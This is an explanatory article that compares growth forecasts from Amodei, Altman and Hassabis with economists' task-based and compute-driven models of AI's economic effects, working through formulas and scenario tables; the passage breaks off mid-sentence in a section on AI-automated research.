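# AI lab leaders' economic growth claims compared with economists' models

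## What have Amodei, Altman and Hassabis said about economic growth?

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis run Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. All three expect AI to make economies grow much faster than they do now. Amodei has given figures, mostly between 10 and 20 percent a year. Altman has described the shape of a growth curve, and Hassabis has compared AI's effect to the Industrial Revolution. Many economists who model the effects of AI predict much lower growth. To judge who is right, it helps to know which economies the three men were talking about and what conditions they attached.

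The claims are about real GDP growth, the yearly percentage change in an economy's output after adjusting for inflation. In the United States it has recently been about 2 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) treats growth per person in the richest countries as constant over 150 years and defines "explosive growth" as rates above 30 percent.

Poorer countries can grow faster than richer ones by adopting technology and methods that those countries already use, which economists call catch-up growth. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10 percent a year this way in the last decades of the twentieth century. The United States already uses the most advanced technology and methods, so it can't grow this way. A prediction of 10 percent annual growth therefore has precedents for Ethiopia but not for the United States.

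Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become large differences in the size of an economy. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
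| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 51 |

How long faster growth lasts matters as much as the rate, and a forecast of "10 percent growth" could mean a temporary rise or one that continues for decades. If a new technology raises output by half, once, over five years, annual growth runs about 8 percentage points higher for those five years and then drops back, which is called a level effect.

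### Amodei's 20 percent and where it came from

Amodei's figures come from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he asked what the world might look like five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The five to ten years start when such a system exists, so every number in the essay depends on someone building one.

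In much of the essay, Amodei explains why even this would not transform everything at once. Economists define the marginal returns to labour or capital as how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and listed what he thought would hold back a very intelligent system. Cells take time to grow, and hardware takes time to build. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where more intelligence cannot replace a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic and hard to predict. People are also constrained by laws, habits and governments, and by the laws of physics. He expected AI to get around many of these obstacles in time, but never all of them.

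Amodei expected high returns from AI in biology. He guessed that it could make major discoveries at ten or more times the present rate, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He wrote that he was less confident that AI could address inequality and economic growth than that it could invent fundamental technologies, because economies involve many human constraints and are complex in themselves.

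After that warning, Amodei called 20 percent annual GDP growth in the developing world a "dream scenario", perhaps a goal to aim for, and added that it is "not what happens by default". Ten percentage points would come from better economic decisions, with AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks matching or surpassing the human planners behind East Asia's rise. The other ten would come from AI-accelerated technologies, including medicine, spreading on their own as mobile phones did in Africa. He did not explain why the two contributions should add up, and they may well overlap, since good economic policy works partly by helping a country absorb new technology.

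Amodei also said the scenario would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in five to ten years. He started from about $2,000 a head, which at 20 percent growth a year becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000 at market exchange rates, so the region would nearly reach it in ten years but would be far short after five. This calculation treats the 20 percent as growth per head, but Amodei wrote of GDP. Because the region's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, income per head would rise by about 17 percent a year and reach about $9,700 after a decade. It would take about two more years to reach China's present level.

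Amodei's claim that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level of income per person is harder to defend. Ten years of 20 percent annual growth multiplies income by 6.2. To reach the $75,000 per person that he gives for the United States, a country would have to start at about $12,000, which is close to China's current level and far above that of most poor countries.

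Amodei's essay gives no growth rate for rich countries. He comes closest in a note on Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes, where he reports hearing that an extra half a percentage point or one point of productivity growth a year would transform their finances. He adds that the gains "could be much larger than this".

### How the figure moved to rich countries

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted Amodei describing a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget is balanced", cancer is cured and 20 percent of people have no job. The mention of the budget and the surrounding warning to the US government indicate that he meant the United States. This was one of several scenarios, and he raised it to warn about unemployment.

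Amodei again paired high growth with high unemployment at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, this time with smaller numbers. In Chiang's *Read With Me*, a blogger's transcript of his interview there with the Wall Street Journal, he says that "five or 10% GDP growth" together with 10 percent unemployment would be unprecedented but not logically inconsistent. Because he was describing what could happen, the remark is weak evidence that he forecasts growth of 5 or 10 percent.

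Later that month, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks. In it he wrote that his earlier essay had suggested "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible", which is the sentence people now tend to have in mind. But the earlier essay gave a single figure for the developing world, presented it as a dream scenario, and did not use the word "sustained". The new essay then deals largely with American fortunes and taxes, so a reader will naturally take the range to cover the United States.

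The change matters because the old argument is hard to apply to countries that already use the best technology. Half of the original 20 percent depended on repeating what East Asian planners had done, which was to catch up with richer economies. The other half depended on the spread of new technology, which could apply anywhere, but Amodei has not worked out how many percentage points it would add in countries that already use the best technology. In 2026 he says that faster science, biomedical innovation, manufacturing, supply chains and finance are "almost guaranteed" to bring much faster growth. This list supports the claim that growth will speed up, but not any particular rate.

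If the American economy usually grows 2 percent a year, growth of 10 percent would fit about five ordinary years of growth into one, and growth of 20 percent would fit in about nine. At the top of Amodei's range, the whole economy would therefore speed up nearly as much as he expected biology to, and biology was the field where he thought intelligence would help most. In 2024 he had given reasons to expect a smaller speedup in the economy.

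By February 2026 Amodei had settled on a rough range for growth, which he gave in two interviews that month. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) trace a figure of 10 to 15 percent to his New York Times interview of 12 February. They consider 4 to 5 percent a better guess for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. The day after the Times interview, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that growth might reach 10 to 20 percent a year, and again said he had made this claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

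In that conversation, Amodei used the number as an upper limit. Patel had asked why Anthropic did not spend far more on computing power if a country of geniuses was only a year or two away. Amodei answered that the industry's computing power was tripling every year and that the economy could not keep pace: "we're not gonna get 300% growth in the economy". (A tripling is 200 percent growth, but the error does not affect his argument.) Once computing makes up most of what an economy produces, it can grow no faster than the economy does. Fortune (2026), reporting on the interview, added that he also limited spending because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Amodei was therefore arguing that growth would be slower than some of his peers in the industry expected.

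He also worried about where the growth would happen, and described to Patel a world in which Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it grow by 50 percent a year while everywhere else continues much as before. A national average could hide this for a while. Suppose such an enclave begins with a tenth of a country's output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest grows by 2 percent. National growth would be 6.8 percent in the first year and almost 23 percent in the sixth, even though growth outside the enclave stayed at 2 percent throughout. A forecast of 10 to 20 percent national growth is therefore as consistent with this kind of concentrated growth as with a general boom.

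Amodei still takes limiting factors into account. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he invoked Amdahl's Law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the process runs at most ten times faster. Economists who build the same idea into their growth models use the term "weak links" for unautomated tasks that hold back total output however cheap the other tasks become. Amodei thus accepts the mechanism behind many of the low forecasts, but he expects the slow parts to stop limiting growth fairly soon. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that AI companies find the gaps in a model's abilities and fix them through training, often within months.

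### Altman's curve

Altman's main statement on growth is a February 2025 post called *Three Observations*. He writes that the economic growth ahead "looks astonishing" but gives no GDP figure. He then makes three claims about the economics of AI: a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

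The first and third claims combine into something more definite than they look. Write *R* for resources, *I* for intelligence and *V* for value. The logarithm in the first claim means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same fixed amount of intelligence:

*I* = *k* · ln *R*

This sounds discouraging for investors, who must pay ten times more for every equal step. But suppose value rises exponentially with intelligence, so that *V* = e^(*aI*) for some constant *a*. Substituting the first equation gives

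*V* = e^(*ak* · ln *R*) = *R*^(*ak*)

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value is a power of resources, with exponent *ak*. Returns diminish if *ak* is below 1, meaning that doubling the resources less than doubles the value, and increase if *ak* is above 1.

Altman claims that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, *I*. Such value eventually outgrows e^(*aI*) for every *a*, and so it outgrows every fixed power of *R*. One example is *V* = e^(*I*²), which equals *R*^(ln *R*) when *k* = 1, so the exponent rises with resources. Once the exponent passes 1, each doubling of investment more than doubles the value. Altman therefore concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

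None of this implies a particular growth rate. Altman writes "eventually" without giving a date, and his post includes no measurement that would fix the exponent at today's scale. Even the plain exponential version fits almost any forecast. If resources grow tenfold a year, an exponent of 0.01 gives a 2.3 percent annual rise in value, about the current US growth rate, while an exponent of 0.1 gives 26 percent. Socioeconomic value also differs from GDP, which counts public services and what people produce for sale but would only partly capture much of what Altman looks forward to, such as cures and free time.

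Altman writes that by 2035 anyone should be able to use intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. But he also expects life to go on mostly the same in the short run and some industries to change very little. He thinks the price of land may rise steeply while many other goods become cheap. He therefore accepts that some things will stay scarce, and the economists' doubts start from the same point.

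### Hassabis's ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for AI with the full range of human abilities, to the Industrial Revolution. On the 20VC podcast, he said its effect would be ten times as large and come ten times as fast, "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He repeated the comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June 2026, where he multiplied the two tens into "a hundred X" and said that this was probably an underestimate. In between, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported his vision of "radical abundance" and a new golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, again without a growth rate.

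Converting the comparison into a yearly growth rate requires assumptions about how much the Industrial Revolution raised output and what the "ten times" multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that British output per head doubled over a century. That is growth of only 0.7 percent a year, which is slow by modern standards. The same doubling in a decade would be growth of 7.2 percent a year. If the gain were also ten times larger, output per head would rise by 1,000 percent instead of 100 percent, reaching eleven times its starting level after a decade, or growth of about 27 percent a year. If output had tripled over the century instead, the same calculation would give 36 percent. Taking "a hundred X" literally and multiplying the 0.7 percent rate by a hundred gives about 70 percent a year.

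So the phrase is compatible with growth below Amodei's range or far above the threshold for an explosion. Hassabis did not say which reading he meant, and he gave no GDP forecast. He uses "impact" to include medicine, energy and how societies organise themselves. He told the Stanford audience that there was "huge uncertainty" and that some of his peers were far too certain. He also said that economists tend to ask him where AI is showing up in GDP, and that their scepticism astounds him. He would like them to assume that ten Industrial Revolutions are coming and start planning for what follows.

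## Why do most task-based models predict far slower growth?

The scepticism that astounds Hassabis rests largely on task-based models. In these models, an economy's output comes from a long list of tasks, such as ploughing, typing, driving and diagnosing, each done by either people or machines. New technology raises output when machines take over more of the tasks or get better at the ones they already do. Economists who use these models usually treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation.

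Most task-based models forecast slower growth for one of two reasons. Some economists expect AI to take over only a few tasks in the next decade, while others assume it will take over many but find that the remaining tasks still limit output.

### A short formula with disputed inputs

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements. If fuel makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the whole economy saves 0.5 percent. For AI, the rule becomes

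productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the numbers Acemoglu used. AI could do or help with tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, and firms would profit from using it for 23 percent of those, so it affects 4.6 percent of tasks. It cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value they add, so the overall cost saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

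Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula, also in 2024, and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do or help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

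The gap comes from four inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each, by factors of 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about ten. By their estimate, AI would add roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth of 2 percent, a large gain by historical standards but still far below Amodei's range.

Both sets of inputs describe the AI of 2023 and 2024, not powerful AI, which by Amodei's definition could handle nearly any task that a person does at a computer. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points and Amodei's 10 to 20 percent are therefore forecasts about different technologies, and neither refutes the other.

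The inputs are also dated. In March 2026, Imas judged in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised national data were showing signs of productivity gains from AI. Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points a year would be too small to notice in such data, so if Imas is right, the figure is too low. The MIT Stone Center now lists a third set of inputs, which Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues chose in 2026 for Anthropic's scenarios. Their cautious version gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over six years. Their extreme version assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that people use it in 60 percent of cases and that it more than doubles productivity when used. This gives a gain of 13.4 percent over the same period, or 2.1 points a year.

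The formula can't produce double-digit growth over a decade, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every firm used it and labour costs fell to zero, the gain would equal labour's share of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. But Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of costs as fixed. When a task becomes very cheap, its share changes, and the effect on growth depends on how well other tasks can replace it.

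### How the remaining tasks limit output

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, an economy can use much more of the cheap tasks to make up for less of the others. If it is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, and spending shifts towards them. The cheap task then makes up a smaller share of costs, so each further improvement in it is worth less. The tasks that machines have not taken over become weak links that limit output, much like Amodei's limiting factors.

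Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now carries 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent.

The idea goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that the industries with the fastest productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built it into a task-based model and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, but they still earn about two-thirds of all income because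 the few they keep are so valuable. The economy grows at a steady rate.

The size of the limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks make up a share *s* of all costs. Set today's output, *Y*, to 1. In the standard model, output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ is a sum in which each group of tasks counts for its share of costs, so at the start the sum is *s* + (1−*s*) = 1. When σ is below 1 the power is negative, and an unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The free tasks therefore drop out of the sum, only 1−*s* is left, and output becomes

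*Y* = (1−*s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that nothing else changes, so the workers whose tasks AI has taken do nothing at all. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−*s*) times as much labour, and output rises by that factor as well:

*Y* = (1−*s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

The higher figure is an upper limit. It treats labour as the only thing the remaining tasks need, and assumes that a former accountant is as good at wiring a house as an electrician. Here are the results when AI makes half of all tasks free:

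| What the freed workers do | σ | Output (before = 1) | Extra growth a year, if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.75% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2.00 | 7.2% |
| Move to the remaining tasks | 0.2 | 2.38 | 9.1% |
| Move to the remaining tasks | 0.5 | 4.00 | 14.9% |

The same technical achievement could add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth or raise it to the middle of Amodei's range. All four results are level effects, meaning that the extra growth stops once AI has taken over its half of the tasks. Even 14.9 percent a year would therefore not be the "sustained" growth that Amodei wrote about in 2026.

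Such a ceiling conflicts with Altman's claim that value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence. As long as AI does the same set of tasks, making it smarter only brings output closer to the ceiling, and the curve flattens. Altman's curve is possible only if smarter AI keeps taking over new tasks, which raises the ceiling without limit as *s* approaches 1. At σ = 0.5, if the freed workers stayed idle, output could rise tenfold if AI did 90 percent of tasks and a hundredfold if it did 99 percent.

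Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked on both of these papers, draws the most cautious conclusion from this arithmetic. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that AI may well speed up growth but argues that machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links. According to the blog Conversable Economist, he calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

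With *s* = 0.5 and the freed workers idle, the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model, also gives their σ as 0.2, so the illustration almost certainly uses that value, and it matches the first row of the table. With σ at 0.5, GDP would double. Even at 0.2, it could more than double if the replaced office workers found useful work elsewhere, as displaced farm workers did. The 19 percent is a fair illustration of how much weak links can limit growth, but a poor central estimate of what automating all cognitive work would do.

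The value of σ is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily firms replace workers with capital in general, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7 in the studies they cite. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because part of the flexibility the estimates measure comes from firms automating more tasks. In January 2026 they used 0.5 and found that perfect automation of a third of GDP would raise output by 50 percent. When they lowered σ to 0.3 in March, the gain fell to 18 percent.

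### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

These calculations compare two points in time. To trace a path between them, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, which official statistics don't record. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

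Jones and Tonetti combine this with official data on output, labour and capital, and estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this difference, because once a machine takes over a task, productivity at that task grows at the machine's rate. They calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would have been lost if the division of work between people and machines had stayed as it was that year.

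The ChatGPT estimates are weak evidence. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

Their model of the future contains a feedback loop. Part of the economy's output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including those in research, which raises output again. A single number, Φ, measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up until income becomes infinite, which in a simplified version of the model takes

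years to infinite income = 1 / ((Φ−1) × initial growth rate)

The January draft put Φ at 1.4 and initial growth at 1.4 percent, which gives nearly 180 years. In that draft, output is 4 percent higher in 2040 than under constant growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. (This 19 percent is unrelated to Jones's illustration.) The March version set σ at 0.3 and revised other inputs. Its gains are 3 percent in 2040 and 13 percent in 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Jones's May slides give gains of 4 and 15 percent. The near-term forecast has therefore barely moved, despite the change in σ.

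The speed at which machines improve makes a much bigger difference. In a second version of the March simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, where this scenario is called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth climbs to 13 percent.

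A model that economists cite against fast growth can produce growth in Amodei's range within 15 years. The forecast of 4 percent more output by 2040 depends on both weak links and the assumption that automation will continue much as it has since 1950. However, the fast version, which assumes AI will make all machines improve like computers, starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year. That is about twice the actual American rate, so the assumed effect on growth has yet to appear.

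### Coey's objections

Economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about whether the past is a good guide to growth with AI. Responding to the January figures in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes.

One change to the model is to let innovators target the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the reward for automating a bottleneck grows as it takes up more of total spending. If half of all tasks became free, the other half would go from half of all costs to all of them, and the reward for improving each remaining task would double relative to the size of the economy.

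This is a gap in the model, but it weakens the forecast less than it seems to. Inventors had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate of automation already includes whatever automation that incentive produced. Schools and hospitals have offered large rewards for labour-saving inventions for decades and still employ a great many people. For Coey's point to change the forecast, AI would have to make inventors better at removing bottlenecks than before. It may do so, but the size of the reward alone is not evidence that it will.

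Coey also objects that the model leaves out AI that improves itself. Research is a single activity in the model, and an idea for a better AI system counts the same as an idea for a better tractor. In a test in the January draft, Jones and Tonetti assumed that AI raises research productivity once, by 25 percent, and output after 20 years was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent. Their result is very sensitive to research productivity, and a one-off rise of 25 percent is small compared with the gains AI companies hope for, so Coey's criticism is strong on this point. Even so, AI that gets rapidly better at research and programming leaves the physical weak links in place until it also produces machines that can do the physical work.

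Another objection concerns how hard new ideas are to find. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on earlier research, that each discovery makes the next one more difficult, so they set a parameter, φ, to −2. Coey argues that AI could change that by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. If φ rose to −1 and everything else stayed the same, the March version's Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode instead of levelling off. With initial growth of 2 percent, however, the simplified formula puts infinite income more than a century away, so the change has little effect on a forecast for 2035.

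Coey's other main suggestion is to count AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. This would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. But in the model, a digital worker that can do a human task is a machine that has taken over that task, so the suggestion amounts to assuming that automation will be faster than before. Coey accepts that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he has not built one, so his objections give good reasons to distrust the 4 percent figure but no alternative figure.

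Bayesian Investor instead predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower path implies the 2040s or later. The argument for the earlier date relies mainly on AI's rapid progress on computer tasks, and the blogger offers much less evidence that physical work will follow at the same pace.

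Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is only partly right, because scarce energy or land would limit output in the same way. But a country can build power stations much faster than it can raise and train workers, so an energy limit would rise faster than a labour limit.

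## Which models reach growth of 10 percent a year or more, and on what assumptions?

Weak links slow growth in task-based models, but they don't rule out a few very fast years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy from 2026 to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. It sets σ at 0.5 and still reaches growth of 15.4 percent a year. Earlier calculations by Charles Jones, one of the paper's five authors, were far more cautious.

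| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Points of growth from TFP | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Points from capital and labour | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
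| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(The growth rates are logarithmic changes. As an ordinary percentage, 15.4 would be 16.6.)

Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in the best year of the dot-com boom, but only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. It assumes that AI can do half of all human work and is used for 60 percent of that half, so that AI does 30 percent of human work by 2030, with productivity 2.2 times as high. It also assumes that AI does the job alone in 90 percent of cases instead of helping a worker, and that no new human tasks replace the lost ones. This last assumption departs from history, since by the estimates that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and have replaced about half of them since.

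The same inputs give a TFP gain of only about 2 percentage points a year when spread over six years. The growth rate for 2029 is much higher partly because AI's reach, its use and the saving on each task all rise together, and the gain is the product of the three. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of work at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Their formulas imply 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent a year later, so about half of the productivity gain comes in the final year.

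The rest of the growth comes from capital. When AI takes over a task, the firm pays for computers instead of wages, so demand for capital jumps. Total factor productivity supplies 7.3 of the 15.4 percentage points of growth, and capital and labour together supply the other 8.1. Unemployment is rising fast that year, so labour's contribution is almost certainly negative and capital's is almost certainly more than 8.1 points. The owners of capital also receive nearly all of the gains. Total labour income in 2030 is within 1 percent of what it would have been without AI.

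This growth requires investors to supply the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the price of renting it. They acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that firms can install it in a year or two. If the response is 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in 2030 is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent below its no-AI path instead of 10 percent above. The model also doesn't account for people having less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon, which would likely slow growth by making capital scarcer and more expensive.

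Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. The 15.4 percent is therefore one year's growth rate and does not support a claim of "sustained" growth. In the model, AI can do only office and professional work, which employs 62 percent of workers. AI's share of work rises by 12 percentage points in 2030. If the curves continued past that year, the share would rise by only 5 points in 2032, and growth would slow unless robots began to take over physical work.

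They also asked 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI and ran the model on each complete set of answers. The median person's answers implied growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and about a quarter of people's answers implied 10 percent or more.

### Growth that pays for more computing power

Korinek and colleagues chose in advance how AI would progress. In a compute-driven model, AI's progress depends on how much people invest in computing power. The best-known example is *GATE* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI built to simulate the world economy.

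In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and more efficient algorithms. Together these determine how much useful computation is available. Developers can use that computation to train systems that can do more kinds of task, or to run more copies of existing systems, which adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. Either way, output rises, and part of the extra output buys more chips. Human labour has no such feedback loop, because a richer economy doesn't produce more people.

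*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. These results surprised the model's builders. GATE does include bottlenecks, but its default setting (ρ = −0.65, or σ of about 0.6) makes them slightly weaker than in Anthropic's scenarios, where σ is 0.5.

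Two models with similar bottlenecks give similar results at a similar point. In one, growth reaches 15 percent when AI does 30 percent of human work, and in the other it reaches a little over 20 percent when AI could do 30 percent of tasks. Their results differ more after that. Tasks in GATE vary only in how much computation they require, so the model does not distinguish between writing a contract and repairing a roof, and with enough chips AI eventually does everything. If computing power alone will not produce capable robots, GATE's projections for later years are its least reliable.

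Potlogea and Ho don't believe the dates either. *GATE*'s default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged to their Stargate data centres. The figure is high partly because the potential gain from automating work is so large, since the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. It is also high because *GATE* assumes a single planner who invests for the good of everyone and, in the default run, knows exactly how much computation each task will require.

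To get more believable results, Potlogea and Ho added three assumptions together: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks find no others. Growth is then 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and still passes 30 percent around full automation. In a separate run with only the first two changes, the best level of investment for 2025 falls from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent.

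Potlogea and Ho take the gap between these figures and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Everything in GATE depends on investment, so an error of this size in the first year makes the model's dates for later growth nearly worthless. The error matters less for the link between the share of tasks automated and the growth rate, which depends more on σ and on how quickly automation proceeds.

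In GATE, AI improves chips and algorithms but doesn't speed up research in medicine, materials or any other field, so the model may understate growth late in the automation process. But it also leaves out shortages of training data, which would slow automation.

### What happens if AI can do everything

An earlier paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), also sets σ at 0.5 and compares four paths for automation. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Long-run growth equals that rate divided by 1−σ, which gives 2 percent, about the American average. In two other paths, machines can do every task after 20 years and five years respectively, and the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover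 after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

The 18 percent has a simple origin. Once machines can do everything, output is proportional to the number of machines, and the growth rate is

(*A* − depreciation − impatience) / 2 = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

Here *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and dividing by 2 reflects people's wish to keep their consumption fairly steady over time. Each dollar of machines yields 50 cents of output a year, a return of 40 percent after depreciation. At that return, people in the model save 56 percent of what they produce. If they saved 25 percent, closer to what rich countries save now, growth would be 2.5 percent. Growth also depends heavily on *A*. If a dollar of machines yielded 30 cents instead of 50, the same formula would give growth of 8 percent.

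This is a steady rate that could continue for decades, unlike Anthropic's 15.4 percent, so it is the closest match to the "sustained" growth Amodei has described. But wages collapse, because a worker can then earn no more than a machine would cost to do the same job. The growth also requires that nothing else run short. When Korinek and Suh add land or minerals in fixed supply, with a 10 percent share of income, each new machine has less of them to work with and growth eventually stops. Better technology could offset that shortage, which is one reason it matters whether AI can automate research.

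### AI that speeds up research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask how much research AI would have to do before each improvement brought the next one sooner. By "explosive" they mean growth that keeps accelerating, even if it takes a long time to reach 30 percent a year.

Start with one technology, such as AI software, and call its quality *S*. With a fixed number of researchers, its growth rate is proportional to

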